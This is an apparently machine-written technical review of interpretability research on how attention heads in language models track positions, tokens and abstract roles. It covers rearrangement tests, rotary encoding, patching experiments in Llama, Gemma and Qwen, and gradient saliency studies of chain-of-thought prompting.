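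## Testing whether a head follows positions or tokens

Urrutia and colleagues test whether a head follows positions or tokens by rearranging the tokens and checking whether the head's scores stay in place or move with them.

### Scores that stay and scores that move

Suppose a head gives the numbers 5, 4 and 7 scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows what happens when the 5 and the 4 swap places.

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
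|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokens | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Original scores | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokens after the exchange | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Scores of a position-following head | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores of a token-following head | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For the formal definitions, let $L(x_j, j)$ be the score that a head gives to the vector $x_j$ at position $j$, always from the same attending token. Let $\pi$ be any rearrangement of the earlier positions. The head acts positionally on a text if, for every $\pi$ and $j$,

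$$L(x_{\pi(j)},\,j)=L(x_j,\,j)$$

and symbolically if

$$L(x_j,\,\pi(j))=L(x_j,\,j)$$

A head that follows positions gives the same score to a different vector in the same position, while a head that follows tokens gives the same score to a vector that has moved to another position.

Both definitions describe how a head behaves on one text, so a head can follow positions in one prompt and tokens in another. They also allow where a head attends to depend on the attending token. A head that attends two places back from a 2 and six places back from a 6 still counts as position-following, although its attention doesn't have a fixed layout.

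A head can meet both conditions only if all its scores are equal. Urrutia and colleagues also prove a version of this for heads that only come close:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{scores})\le \overline{\delta_{\text{pos}}^{\,2}}+\overline{\delta_{\text{sym}}^{\,2}}$$

The two terms on the right are the average squared departures from the two definitions, taken over all rearrangements and positions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have a variance of 2/3, so for a head with these scores, at least one of the two averages must be 1/3 or more.

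### Measuring heads that do some of both

Most real heads fit neither definition exactly. To measure how close they come, Urrutia and colleagues divide the text into blocks and calculate the average attention weight in each. They then exchange two blocks, $i$ and $j$, and run the model again. If the weights at the two places are $d_i$ and $d_j$ before the exchange and $d'_i$ and $d'_j$ after it, the scores are

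$$s_{\text{pos}}=\sum \alpha_{ij}\cos\big((d'_i,d'_j),(d_i,d_j)\big),\qquad s_{\text{sym}}=\sum \alpha_{ij}\cos\big((d'_i,d'_j),(d_j,d_i)\big)$$

where the sums run over all the exchanges. The cosine similarity is 1 if two pairs of weights have the same proportions, and 0 if one pair has all its weight in the first place and the other has it all in the second.

The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ gives more weight to exchanges that should move a lot of attention. It is proportional to $e^{|d_i-d_j|/\tau}$, and the factors sum to 1. Exchanging two blocks that receive nearly equal attention reveals little, because the result looks the same whether attention stays at the positions or moves with the tokens. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly large differences dominate.

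The scores 2, 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The next table shows the measure for a head that follows only positions, with each token treated as a block and $\tau$ set to 0.1 for illustration.

| Places exchanged | Difference in weight | Factor α | Cosine for staying | Cosine for moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.65 |
| First and third | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.27 |
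| Second and third | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.65 |

The positional score is 1, as expected, but the symbolic score is 0.34, and would be 0.52 without the factors. A middling symbolic score therefore doesn't show that a head partly follows tokens, and it is only meaningful alongside the positional score.

The cosine also ignores how much attention the two blocks receive in total. This is useful for heads with an attention sink. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token, the score depends only on how it distributes the rest. But the positional score also stays at 1 if a rearrangement cuts the attention to both blocks by 90% and leaves their proportions unchanged.

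### How rotary encoding allows both

Without position encoding, a head's score for a token is the dot product of the query and the token's key. Position doesn't enter the calculation, so the score moves with the token's vector and the head always follows tokens. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026), a paper on image models, contains a short proof that the outputs move too. Rearranging the input vectors rearranges the queries, keys and values in the same way, and the softmax preserves that order.

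In a left-to-right model, each token attends to a different number of earlier tokens, so its vector could come to contain its own position. A later head that responded to this information would count as token-following, even though it was following position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, cite a proof that models can in principle recover positions this way, but doubt that the result carries over to practice.

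Rotary encoding, which PaLM uses, brings position into the score directly. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one such pair, the contribution to the score is

$$|q|\,|k_j|\cos\big(\theta\,(i-j)+\varphi_j\big)$$

Here $i-j$ is the distance between the two tokens, $\theta$ is the rotation per token, and $\varphi_j$ is the angle between the query and the key before rotation. The lengths and $\varphi_j$ depend on the vectors, and the rest depends on distance.

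In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Over the 500 tokens of a maths prompt, the slowest pair turns by less than 3 degrees, so its contribution depends almost entirely on the vectors. A head that relies on slow pairs can follow tokens over long distances.

A head can follow positions if all its keys point the same way, so that only distance affects the score. Barbero and colleagues describe a head that attends to the previous token in this way. Its query is a copy of the shared key, turned to line up with the key one place back. For the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, with queries and keys of length 1, the previous token scores 1, the token before it 0.54, and the one before that −0.42. They prove that a head without position encoding can't produce this kind of pattern.

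A single pair is not enough over longer distances because the arrow repeatedly returns to nearly the same angle. In the same example, the token 7 places back gets 0.96 and the token 45 places back gets 0.9998, almost as much as the previous token. Heads can avoid this by combining pairs that turn at different speeds and agree only at the desired distance.

### Which heads do what

Urrutia and colleagues applied their measure to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers of 8 heads. The prompts contained 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. The researchers treated each statement as a block and swapped blocks chosen from nine evenly spaced ones.

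Heads tended to follow positions in the early layers and tokens in the late layers. The balance also shifted with the answer's location, from mostly token-following when the answer was in the first statement to mostly position-following as it moved towards the end. Two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 also showed mostly token-following for questions about the first statement.

When the researchers measured each rotation speed separately, slow pairs mostly followed tokens and moderately fast pairs mostly followed positions. The fastest pairs often scored highly on both measures, which means their contribution was spread almost evenly. One head in layer 12 of Gemma also scored highly on both, because it used slow and moderately fast pairs together.

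The trend across layers has exceptions. In Gemma 7B, an older and larger model, Barbero and colleagues found heads that strongly follow position in both the first and last layers. One in the first layer attends to the previous token, and one in the last layer attends to the current token. Most of the model's heads relied mainly on slow pairs, which the researchers suspect carry information about meaning.

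Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, came closer to a symbol swap by replacing tokens instead of rearranging them. In Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they looked for heads that give at least 0.1 of their attention, on average, to the token a fixed number of places back. All three models had such heads for distances below 5. When the researchers replaced the 500 test texts with 500 sequences of random tokens, each 6,000 tokens long, attention at the fixed distance was generally similar or higher, and for most heads it stayed above half its original value.

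The threshold of 0.1 is low. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which nearly every token must give nearly all its attention to the token at the fixed distance. But Cheng and colleagues also found a mechanism that supports their reading. In these heads, the queries or keys pointed in almost the same direction for every token, so rotary encoding accounted for most of the variation in the scores.

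Such heads can explain only a small part of PaLM's matching heatmaps, because the heatmaps show only attention back to the exemplars. A head that attends fewer than five places back can reach only the last few exemplar tokens. Cheng and colleagues also found fixed distances of over 1,000 tokens, but the average weight at those distances was only about 0.001.

### Learning to count and learning to match

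*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, a follow-up from May 2026, tracked the two scores during training. The researchers trained small models with 12 layers and one head per layer on two tasks. In the number task, the last token is the number of places to count back, so "a z b y c x d w 5" leads to "y". In the letter task, the second letter of the last pair identifies the pair to find, so "a4 b3 c2 d1 fc" leads to "c2". Both tasks also had versions with up to four such steps in a row.

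At the start of training, both scores were high because attention was almost uniform. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly position-following or token-following. The letter task needed only token-following heads, while the number task needed both kinds. In the number task, position-following heads in the early layers counted, and token-following heads in the layers above preserved the result. The number model first learned to take one step, then two, three and four. The letter model learned all four versions at nearly the same time, when the head in its last layer became token-following.

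This timing alone doesn't show that the specialised heads caused the improvement, especially because the study reports only one model per task. The 2025 paper provides more direct evidence from models with one layer, one head and one rotation speed. The models with slow rotation failed at counting, and the ones with fast rotation failed at matching.

The follow-up also tested longer sequences. The models had trained on 17 tokens, and the researchers inserted extra tokens that weren't needed for the answer. The letter model still scored over 90% at 850 tokens, while the number model hardly coped with longer sequences at all. To explain the difference, the researchers built idealised heads for the two tasks and calculated how far the correct token's score can exceed the next highest. For a sequence of length $n$, the gap is at most

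$$\min\Big(1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\Big)\ \text{for counting},\qquad 1-\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi}{A}-n\theta\Big)\ \text{for matching}$$

where $A$ is the number of letters. The limit for counting shrinks because a longer sequence contains more distances at which the arrow almost returns to the same angle. With eight letters and the typical rotation speeds from the second layers of the trained models, going from 17 to 100 tokens lowers the limit from 0.068 to 0.002 for counting, but only from 0.26 to 0.13 for matching.

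The formulas explain the direction of the difference better than its size. With these values, the limit for matching falls to zero at about 291 tokens, but the letter model was still accurate at 850. A trained head can use many rotation speeds, whereas the idealised head has only one.

The researchers also gave one-step versions of the tasks to three commercial models, with reasoning switched off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

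| Sequence length | GPT 5.4: numbers / letters | GPT 5.5: numbers / letters | Claude Sonnet 3.7: numbers / letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 / 96 | 55 / 87 | 40 / 92 |
| 32 | 45 / 99 | 23 / 96 | 15 / 88 |
| 100 | 8 / 85 | 7 / 66 | 6 / 86 |
| 300 | 6 / 40 | 4 / 50 | 5 / 80 |

All three models did much better with letters on long sequences, as the theory predicts. But the researchers saw only the answers, so the results don't show which heads they used. The comparison also favoured letters, because a model had to score at least 85% on the letter task at length 16 to be included but had no minimum score to meet on the number task.

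### Applying the test to PaLM

The rearrangement test would help show how surprising it is that PaLM's heatmaps match. If most of the heads that attend to the exemplars follow tokens, the match is better evidence that heads treat α like 5. But if PaLM resembles Gemma 2, position-following heads are more common in its lower half, where the printed heatmaps come from.

Rearranging can't replace the symbol swap, because exchanging the 5 and the 4 adds no new tokens to the prompt. A head that follows tokens gives the 5 the same score in its new position, but it may give α a completely different one. The two tests are more informative together, as the table shows for Shawn's equation, 5 + 4 = 9.

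| 5 replaced with α | 5 and 4 exchanged | What the head may respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Weights stay in place | A position, or a role tied to it, such as the first number in an equation |
| Same weights | Weights move | Something α takes over from the 5, such as being the number of toys Shawn started with |
| Different weights | Weights move | The particular digit |
| Different weights | Weights stay in place | Something that 5 and 4 share but α lacks, such as being a digit |

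The first row still combines two of the explanations that matter most for PaLM. Swapping whole exemplars could separate them. If Shawn's exemplar is swapped with the one about trees, a head that follows positions will keep attending to the same position, whatever is there now, while a head that tracks the first number in Shawn's equation will attend to that number in its new position.

The results would be harder to interpret in the higher layers. The formal definitions involve rearranging the vectors that enter a head, but the experiments rearrange the text and rerun the whole model. Moving an exemplar changes the text before it, which changes the vectors of its tokens. A head that follows vectors perfectly could therefore appear not to follow tokens. Applying the definitions exactly would require rearranging the vectors just before a single head, without changing the text.

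These vectors can also contain much more than the token's identity. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) examines how Gemma 2 2B learns from exemplars in five simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Its experiments support the idea that the answer tokens in the exemplars gather information about the task and that later heads collect it, although this explains only part of the model's performance. A head that attends to an answer token because of this information would count as token-following, even if it would attend the same way to a different answer token.

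The word "symbolic" therefore means only that a head's scores follow the vectors, whether those vectors contain a digit, a role or a position. A symbolic head need not represent an abstract role, as symbol abstraction heads do, or even look for anything elsewhere in the text. In the researchers' idealised account of the small letter model, at most four of the 12 layers search for a matching letter, and the heads in the others keep each token's information where it is.

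## Heads that encode roles in Llama 3 70B

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether single heads respond to a token's role. It uses pairs of prompts in which the same token has the same position but a different role, and copies the outputs of single heads from one prompt to the other. Rearranging tokens is a poor way to test for roles because a token's role often changes when it moves. The main model is Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64).

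### Three stages for completing a sequence

Each prompt contains two examples of three tokens each and a third sequence without its last token, as in "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe". Here the third token repeats the first (the ABA rule), so the answer is "ks". Under the ABB rule, the third token repeats the second. The tokens are drawn at random from the vocabulary, so the model can't rely on learned associations between them, and every new prompt is in effect a symbol swap. Llama completed 95% of the sequences correctly.

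Yang and colleagues proposed that three types of heads do this in turn.

| Type of head | Layers | Works at | Attends to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Third token of each exemplar | The earlier token that matches it | The third token's role |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | End of the prompt | Third token of each exemplar | The role that should come next |
| Retrieval | Late | End of the prompt | The token with that role in the unfinished sequence | That token |

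In the example, a symbol abstraction head at the second "iac" attends to the first "iac" because the tokens match. It copies the first token's place in the exemplar rather than the token itself, so its output amounts to "repeats the first" and would be much the same for "ptest". At the end of the prompt, a symbolic induction head collects this information from both exemplars. A retrieval head then attends to the first token of the unfinished sequence and copies "ks".

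The word "symbolic" refers here to what a head passes on, not to whether its scores move with the tokens.

### Patching between paired prompts

To find such heads, Yang and colleagues compared a base prompt with two altered versions.

| Prompt | Exemplars | Unfinished sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ABA) | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Roles changed (ABB) | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
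| Answer changed (ABA) | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The first two prompts have the same correct answer, and their corresponding exemplars end with the same tokens, which differ only in role. The researchers recorded a head's output at the third token of each exemplar in the second prompt and inserted it at the same places in the base prompt. This should change nothing if the output encodes the token, but if it encodes the role, the model should apply the ABB rule to "ks ixe" and shift towards "ixe". Because "ixe" isn't the correct answer to either prompt, a head that merely carried over the second prompt's answer couldn't produce this shift.

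They looked for symbolic induction heads with the same pair of prompts, but inserted the output at the end of the prompt. For retrieval heads, they used the third prompt, which keeps the rule and changes the answer, so inserting the output of a head that encodes only the rule would have no effect.

The mediation score measures how far the insertion moves the model towards the predicted answer:

$$s=\big[f^*(\text{ixe})-f^*(\text{ks})\big]-\big[f(\text{ixe})-f(\text{ks})\big]$$

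Here $f$ is the model's raw score (logit) for a next token, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and $f^*$ is the same score after patching. Suppose "ks" has a logit of 14 and "ixe" has 10, and patching changes them to 13.8 and 10.3. The logit of "ixe" minus the logit of "ks" goes from −4 to −3.5, so the mediation score is 0.5.

The researchers averaged the scores over 200 pairs of prompts and used a permutation test to guard against chance findings. In each of 5,000 rounds, they randomly swapped the values from before and after patching, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of rounds had any head above it. There was no similar check for the two PaLM heads for past and future.

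Relatively few heads passed the test, and their individual effects were small. The three types appeared in the predicted order, from early to late layers. Their colour scales end at 0.5, 1 and 1.2. A score of 0.5 corresponds to multiplying the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by only about 1.65, which would rarely change the answer. Yang and colleagues call the heads "causally sufficient" because patching them shifts the output in the predicted direction, but this doesn't mean the heads could do the task without the rest of the model.

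### Attention that shifts with the rule

Yang and colleagues first selected the heads by their effects, then plotted their attention, averaged over 1,378 correctly answered prompts for each rule. The symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token of an exemplar to the first under the ABA rule, and to the second under the ABB rule. The retrieval heads attended to the first token of the unfinished sequence under ABA and to the second under ABB.

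These plots are stronger evidence than the PaLM heatmaps. Patching had already shown that the selected heads affect the answer, whereas the PaLM plots averaged over heads whether or not they mattered. Each prompt also used different random tokens, so a pattern that remains in the average across prompts can't depend on particular tokens. Finally, the two rules allow a comparison between patterns, which the PaLM study lacked.

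The symbolic induction heads are an exception. They attended to the third token of each exemplar under both rules but passed on different roles, so the same attention weights carried different contents. If PaLM has heads like these, their attention would stay the same after a symbol swap, but could also stay the same after a change of pattern.

Whether a head's attention follows tokens or positions doesn't show whether its output encodes a role. When "iac" moves from the first place to the second, a symbol abstraction head's attention moves with it, yet the head's output encodes a role. A retrieval head's output doesn't, although its attention stays on the first place when "ks" and "ixe" swap places under the ABA rule.

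The attention weights were modest. The scales end at 0.2 for the first two types of head and 0.3 for retrieval heads. The plots leave out the marker at the start of the text, which may have acted as an attention sink and received much of the remaining attention.

### How abstract the outputs are

To check what information the heads output, Yang and colleagues measured how similar the heads' outputs were across prompts built from 40 sets of tokens. They compared these similarities with two predictions, one that outputs are alike when the role is the same and another that they are alike when the token is the same. The table shows the correlation with each prediction.

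| Outputs of | Same role | Same token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads also contain some information about the token. The researchers therefore trained a simple linear classifier to identify the role from the heads' outputs, and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The classifier was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, so at least part of the output encodes the role in a way that carries over to new tokens.

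The results for keys and queries match the predictions less well. If symbol abstraction heads compare tokens, their queries and keys should encode tokens more than roles. The queries did, somewhat (0.41 against 0.30), but the keys matched the role prediction much better than the token prediction (0.62 against 0.22). The keys may encode the token's place rather than its role, though. The two can't be told apart in the first two places of an exemplar, because the first token always has role A and the second always has role B.

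Position also mattered for the symbolic induction heads. These heads might find the third token either by the role before it or by its position in the exemplar. Both possibilities predict the same similarities for three-token rules, so the researchers used longer rules such as AABA and ABCB. Position fit the results better, with correlations of 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the previous role. These heads may therefore depend on all exemplars having the same layout.

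A classifier can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested whether three smaller models use such information. Wessel recorded the outputs of symbolic induction heads after ten exemplars and inserted them into prompts with only one. In some runs the two prompts shared tokens, and in others they followed the same rule but had no tokens in common. The table shows percentage accuracy on the ABA rule.

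| Model | No patching | Shared tokens | No shared tokens | Random other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, outputs computed from different tokens worked just as well. In Gemma and Qwen, they kept 69% and 52% of the benefit, so the heads in those two models seem to pass on the role together with something specific to the tokens. Swapping the heads' outputs and counting the answers comes much closer to testing whether a model treats α like 5 than comparing attention weights does, and the result depends on the model.

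Wessel also gave Gemma an unfinished sequence without any exemplars. The model followed the ABA rule in 1% of cases, but in 56% after Wessel inserted the outputs of 16 heads from a prompt with ten ABA exemplars. When the outputs came from ABB exemplars, the model gave the ABB answer instead. Wessel concludes that exemplars mostly supply input to a mechanism the model already has. This is similar to Madaan and colleagues' view that exemplars remind a model of the task, although choosing which of two tokens to repeat needs far less explanation than a word problem.

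The role information may not carry over to a different format. In Llama 3.1 70B, the scores for symbolic induction heads correlated strongly (0.86) with each head's measured contribution to function vectors, which are averaged head outputs that make a model perform a task when researchers add them to another prompt. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that function vectors can change a model's behaviour and still vary with the format of the input. Success with new tokens therefore doesn't guarantee success when the same rule appears in, say, a sentence.

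### Removing the heads, and other models

Patching shows that a head can influence the answer. To test whether the model needs these heads, Yang and colleagues switched them off one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. For all three types of head, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off random heads instead, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after almost all of them were off. They didn't report whether the model could still do other tasks without the high-scoring heads, so some of the drop may reflect more general damage to the model.

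They also tested 12 other models. All nine models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, counting Llama 3.1 70B, did almost perfectly with ten exemplars and had all three types of heads. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads, none of them for the ABB rule. Yet several GPT-2 heads scored highly as symbolic induction heads. A high score at that stage shows that a head's output depends on the rule, but not that the head got the rule from an abstract role.

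The same three stages appeared when Llama 3.1 70B completed letter strings (if "i j k" becomes "i j l", what does "w x y" become?) and word pairs such as "lazy : idle", but the heads were often different. Scores for symbol abstraction heads correlated at only 0.20 between the ABA/ABB task and the letter strings. Scores for symbolic induction heads correlated at −0.63 between synonyms and antonyms. The model doesn't seem to use one set of heads to track roles in every task, so the heads found with random tokens may not be the ones that track roles in the problem about Shawn's toys.

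### What makes a model learn roles

Llama's training data is too large and varied to show why these heads developed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Li and Webb trained models the size of GPT-2 Small (12 layers of 12 heads) from scratch on a shorter version of the task, with one exemplar and one unfinished sequence. They found three symbol abstraction heads in one early layer, with the expected attention patterns. Webb also worked on the Llama study.

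To test whether a model used roles, they calculated the average vector at the exemplar's third token for each rule, $\hat e_A$ for ABA and $\hat e_B$ for ABB. In an ABA prompt, they then replaced the vector $z$ at this position, in every layer, with

$$z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B$$

The token's own contribution stays in $z$, and only the average difference between the roles changes. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the model then gives the answer the other rule requires.

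The flip rate was 98% when any token could have either role in the training data, but close to zero when half the tokens appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. Both kinds of model were almost always right on new prompts of the kind they had trained on, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference. Similar performance alone is therefore weak evidence that PaLM processes numbers and letters in a similar way.

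Li and Webb measured these flips on prompts that reversed the tokens' roles from training. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the models that had learned fixed roles already failed on such prompts, so part of their low flip rate may come from the unfamiliar prompts. But the result agrees with the experiments on vocabulary size, which didn't reverse any roles. In those experiments, the flip rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

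These measurements come from the point when a model's accuracy first reached 95%. With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after that. The models had apparently first learned a solution based on the statistics of particular tokens and later replaced it. A much smaller model with two layers skipped the first solution. It took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did.

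If this applies to large language models, numbers are good candidates for abstract roles, because the same number can be a starting amount in one word problem and a result in another. Dates are similar. An athlete's name has a much more fixed role, because it nearly always refers to the same person and the same sport. This is speculative, and Li and Webb say it is unclear how such training dynamics unfold in large models.

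### Roles without attention

Li and Webb also changed the network's design. The flip rate stayed at 100% when queries, keys and values shared one set of vectors, and when each position had its own feed-forward weights. It fell to about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product between queries and keys. A network with no attention, which received the whole sequence as one long vector, had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 training steps to become accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

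These networks show the same response to the role swap, and they also handle reversed roles if the vocabulary is large enough. They can't have the same attention patterns, and how they represent roles is still unknown. For the PaLM debate, the result means that understanding roles doesn't require any particular attention pattern. In a transformer, attention still has to move information between positions, but feed-forward networks could do much of the remaining processing, which attention plots wouldn't show.

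Even the small transformers only partly resembled Llama. They had symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the vector at the end of the prompt held the two tokens of the unfinished sequence in separate parts, and the later layers rotated these parts when the rule was ABA. To see how a rotation can select a token, suppose that the numbers $a$ and $b$ represent the first and second tokens and that the output depends only on the lower entry. For the ABB rule, the vector stays as it is, and the output is $b$. For the ABA rule, a quarter turn gives

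$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-b\\a\end{pmatrix}$$

and the output is $a$.

Li and Webb support this account with classifiers trained on one rule and tested on the other. In layers 0 to 4, the classifiers always identified a token's role under the new rule. From layer 7 on, they always identified the correct answer instead. This shows when the information changes form, but Li and Webb didn't intervene on the rotation, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the symbol abstraction heads. They suspect that models need a greater variety of rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, to develop the other two types of heads.

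Training data had a similar effect in a second task, in which a model reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall" (the real prompts used arbitrary tokens). The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when every token had a fixed role. Tracking which attribute belongs to which person is a little closer to solving a word problem, but these prompts are also only five tokens long.

### Tests on arithmetic and word problems

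None of these experiments involved numbers or a chain of thought. Other researchers have patched models during arithmetic, but not with the heads that Yang and colleagues found.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B exemplars in which every sum was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. After 16 exemplars, the model applied the same error to new sums 86% of the time. They identified six heads that attend from the last equals sign to the answers in the exemplars. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt with correct sums, the model went back to ordinary addition in every case. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

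These heads pass on an operation, "add one", that applies to whatever numbers come next. Ye and colleagues showed this by adding the outputs of these heads and three weaker heads to prompts like "2 = 2, 3 =", which shifted the model towards 4. The heads are probably not symbolic induction heads. In Llama 2 7B, the equivalent heads were in late layers and did not overlap with the heads that produce function vectors, whereas Yang and colleagues found a close match between function vectors and symbolic induction heads.

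A test on word problems comes closer to the Greek-letter swap. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a problem with letters whose answer is $x-y$. They copied the vector at the last position into the run for a problem with numbers, 5 + 3. With vectors from the middle layers, the model's output shifted from 8 towards 2, the result of 5 − 3, so the vector carried the subtraction but not the numbers. The effect was nearly the same when the two problems had different wording. Llama can therefore represent subtraction from a problem with letters and apply it to numbers.

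This supports the view that the choice of symbols matters little, at least for recognising which operation a problem needs. But the letters were in the question rather than in exemplars, the problems had only one or two steps, and the model answered without writing out its reasoning. The researchers also patched whole layers, so they didn't identify which heads were responsible.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested Llama 3.3 70B with chains of thought, using pairs of problems that were alike except that one needed an extra step. To the longer problem they attached a chain of thought that solved only the shorter one, and they replaced the vector at its last token with the vector from the shorter problem. If this vector contains the plan for the solution, the model should skip the extra step and move on to the final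 answer. Replacing the vector had almost no effect with vectors from layer 30 (0.08, where 1 means full transfer), but the effect rose to 0.88 with vectors from layer 36.

In separate runs without a chain of thought, a classifier could not identify the problem's numbers at the position just before the answer until layer 40. The model seems to determine the operations before it brings in the numbers, which is expected if the plan doesn't depend on the exact values. The comparison is indirect because the classifier and the patch used different prompts. A simple classifier can also miss information that is present in another form.

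Even if PaLM has heads that encode roles, its chains of thought may not depend on them. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studied models that process images as well as text. When the researchers switched off the three heads in Gemma 4 26B that mattered most for recognising relations, the accuracy of its direct answers fell to chance. With the heads still off, it got every answer right when it used a chain of thought. The researchers conclude that written reasoning takes a separate route through language. PaLM could write that dogs have four legs and then use that sentence in the next step, whereas Yang and colleagues' model had to produce the missing token immediately.

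## Gradient scores and attention changes on chain-of-thought exemplars

The heatmaps for PaLM only show where attention went. A study can go further by estimating how strongly each token influences the output, or by changing the attention and checking whether the answers change. The patching experiments in Llama were interventions, but their prompts contained no chains of thought. Of three studies that used chain-of-thought prompts, one estimated influence from gradients, another blocked attention to certain exemplar tokens, and the third changed the attention between the labels of logical rules and their text.

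### Saliency scores with and without reasoning steps

A saliency score estimates how strongly an input token influences a model's output. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, calculated such scores from gradients, which show how the answer's logit would respond to a tiny change in a token's vector. If $f$ is the logit and $x_i$ are the entries of the vector, their two basic scores are

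$$S_1=\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|,\qquad S_2=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose a token has the vector (0.5, 2) and the gradient (3, −1). Then $S_1$ is 4, which makes the token look influential, but $S_2$ is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which indicates a weak influence against the answer. Wu and colleagues also found that different methods gave very different values. They added a contrastive version of each score, which replaces the answer's logit with the difference between two logits, such as those for "yes" and "no".

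Their main model was GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and they repeated the experiments on the smaller GPT-Neo and GPT-2 XL. They used 50 questions from each of four datasets, covering film reviews, coin flips, school maths (GSM8K) and common sense. The prompts had eight exemplars, with or without reasoning steps. They marked the relevant tokens in each test question by hand. In the maths questions, these were mostly numbers and words such as "increased".

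Wu and colleagues expected chains of thought to raise the scores of relevant tokens. In GPT-J, the scores fell instead, on all four datasets and with all four methods. They suspect that the extra tokens in the prompt and output dilute the relevant tokens' influence. Another likely reason is that the scores measure only influence on the final answer, with the written steps held fixed. Once a model has written that the crocodile grows 2 inches a year, the 8 in the question may have little further effect on the answer, even though the model needed it earlier.

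Chains of thought made the scores steadier. When the researchers rewrote the maths and coin questions with a different sentence structure but the same vocabulary, the relevant tokens' average scores changed less if the exemplars contained reasoning. This held for all three models, except for GPT-Neo on the coin questions. With reasoning in the exemplars, the scores also varied less across 20 answers that GPT-J gave to the same question with some randomness.

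Part of this steadiness may come from the lower scores. If rewording raises a score from 10 to 14 without chains of thought and from 1 to 1.4 with them, the second increase is ten times smaller, but both are 40%. The maths results are also weak evidence about successful reasoning, because GPT-J solved only one of the 50 original maths questions with plain exemplars and two with chains of thought.

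Gradients also have limits, as the 2019 comparison with attention showed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that gradient maps are often noisy, and *GrAInS* (2025) lists saturation as another weakness. A gradient is saturated when a token matters a lot but a tiny change to it makes no difference, for example because the model is already certain of its answer.

This study estimates influence but doesn't test it by intervening. It also has almost no bearing on whether models are indifferent to symbols, because the rewritten questions kept their numbers and the analysis covered tokens in the test questions. Calculating the scores for the 5 in Shawn's exemplar and for the α that replaces it could make the study relevant.

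### A number copied from the wrong problem

In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) show that a single number in an exemplar can mislead a model. They asked Llama 3 8B how many pans of cupcakes Mary should bake if she has 6 jars of sprinkles, each jar decorates 8 cupcakes, and each pan holds 12. After an exemplar about buying parts for a bike, the model correctly answered 4. After an exemplar about a girl who keeps quarters in jars that hold 160 each, it began with 6 × 160 = 960 and answered 10.

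The choice of exemplar often decides whether a model solves a question. Yan and colleagues ran a model on the GSM8K test set 45 times, each time with a different single exemplar. Overall accuracy averaged 67.7% and stayed within a range of about four points. But only 198 of the 1,319 questions had the same result every time, with 146 always solved and 52 always failed.

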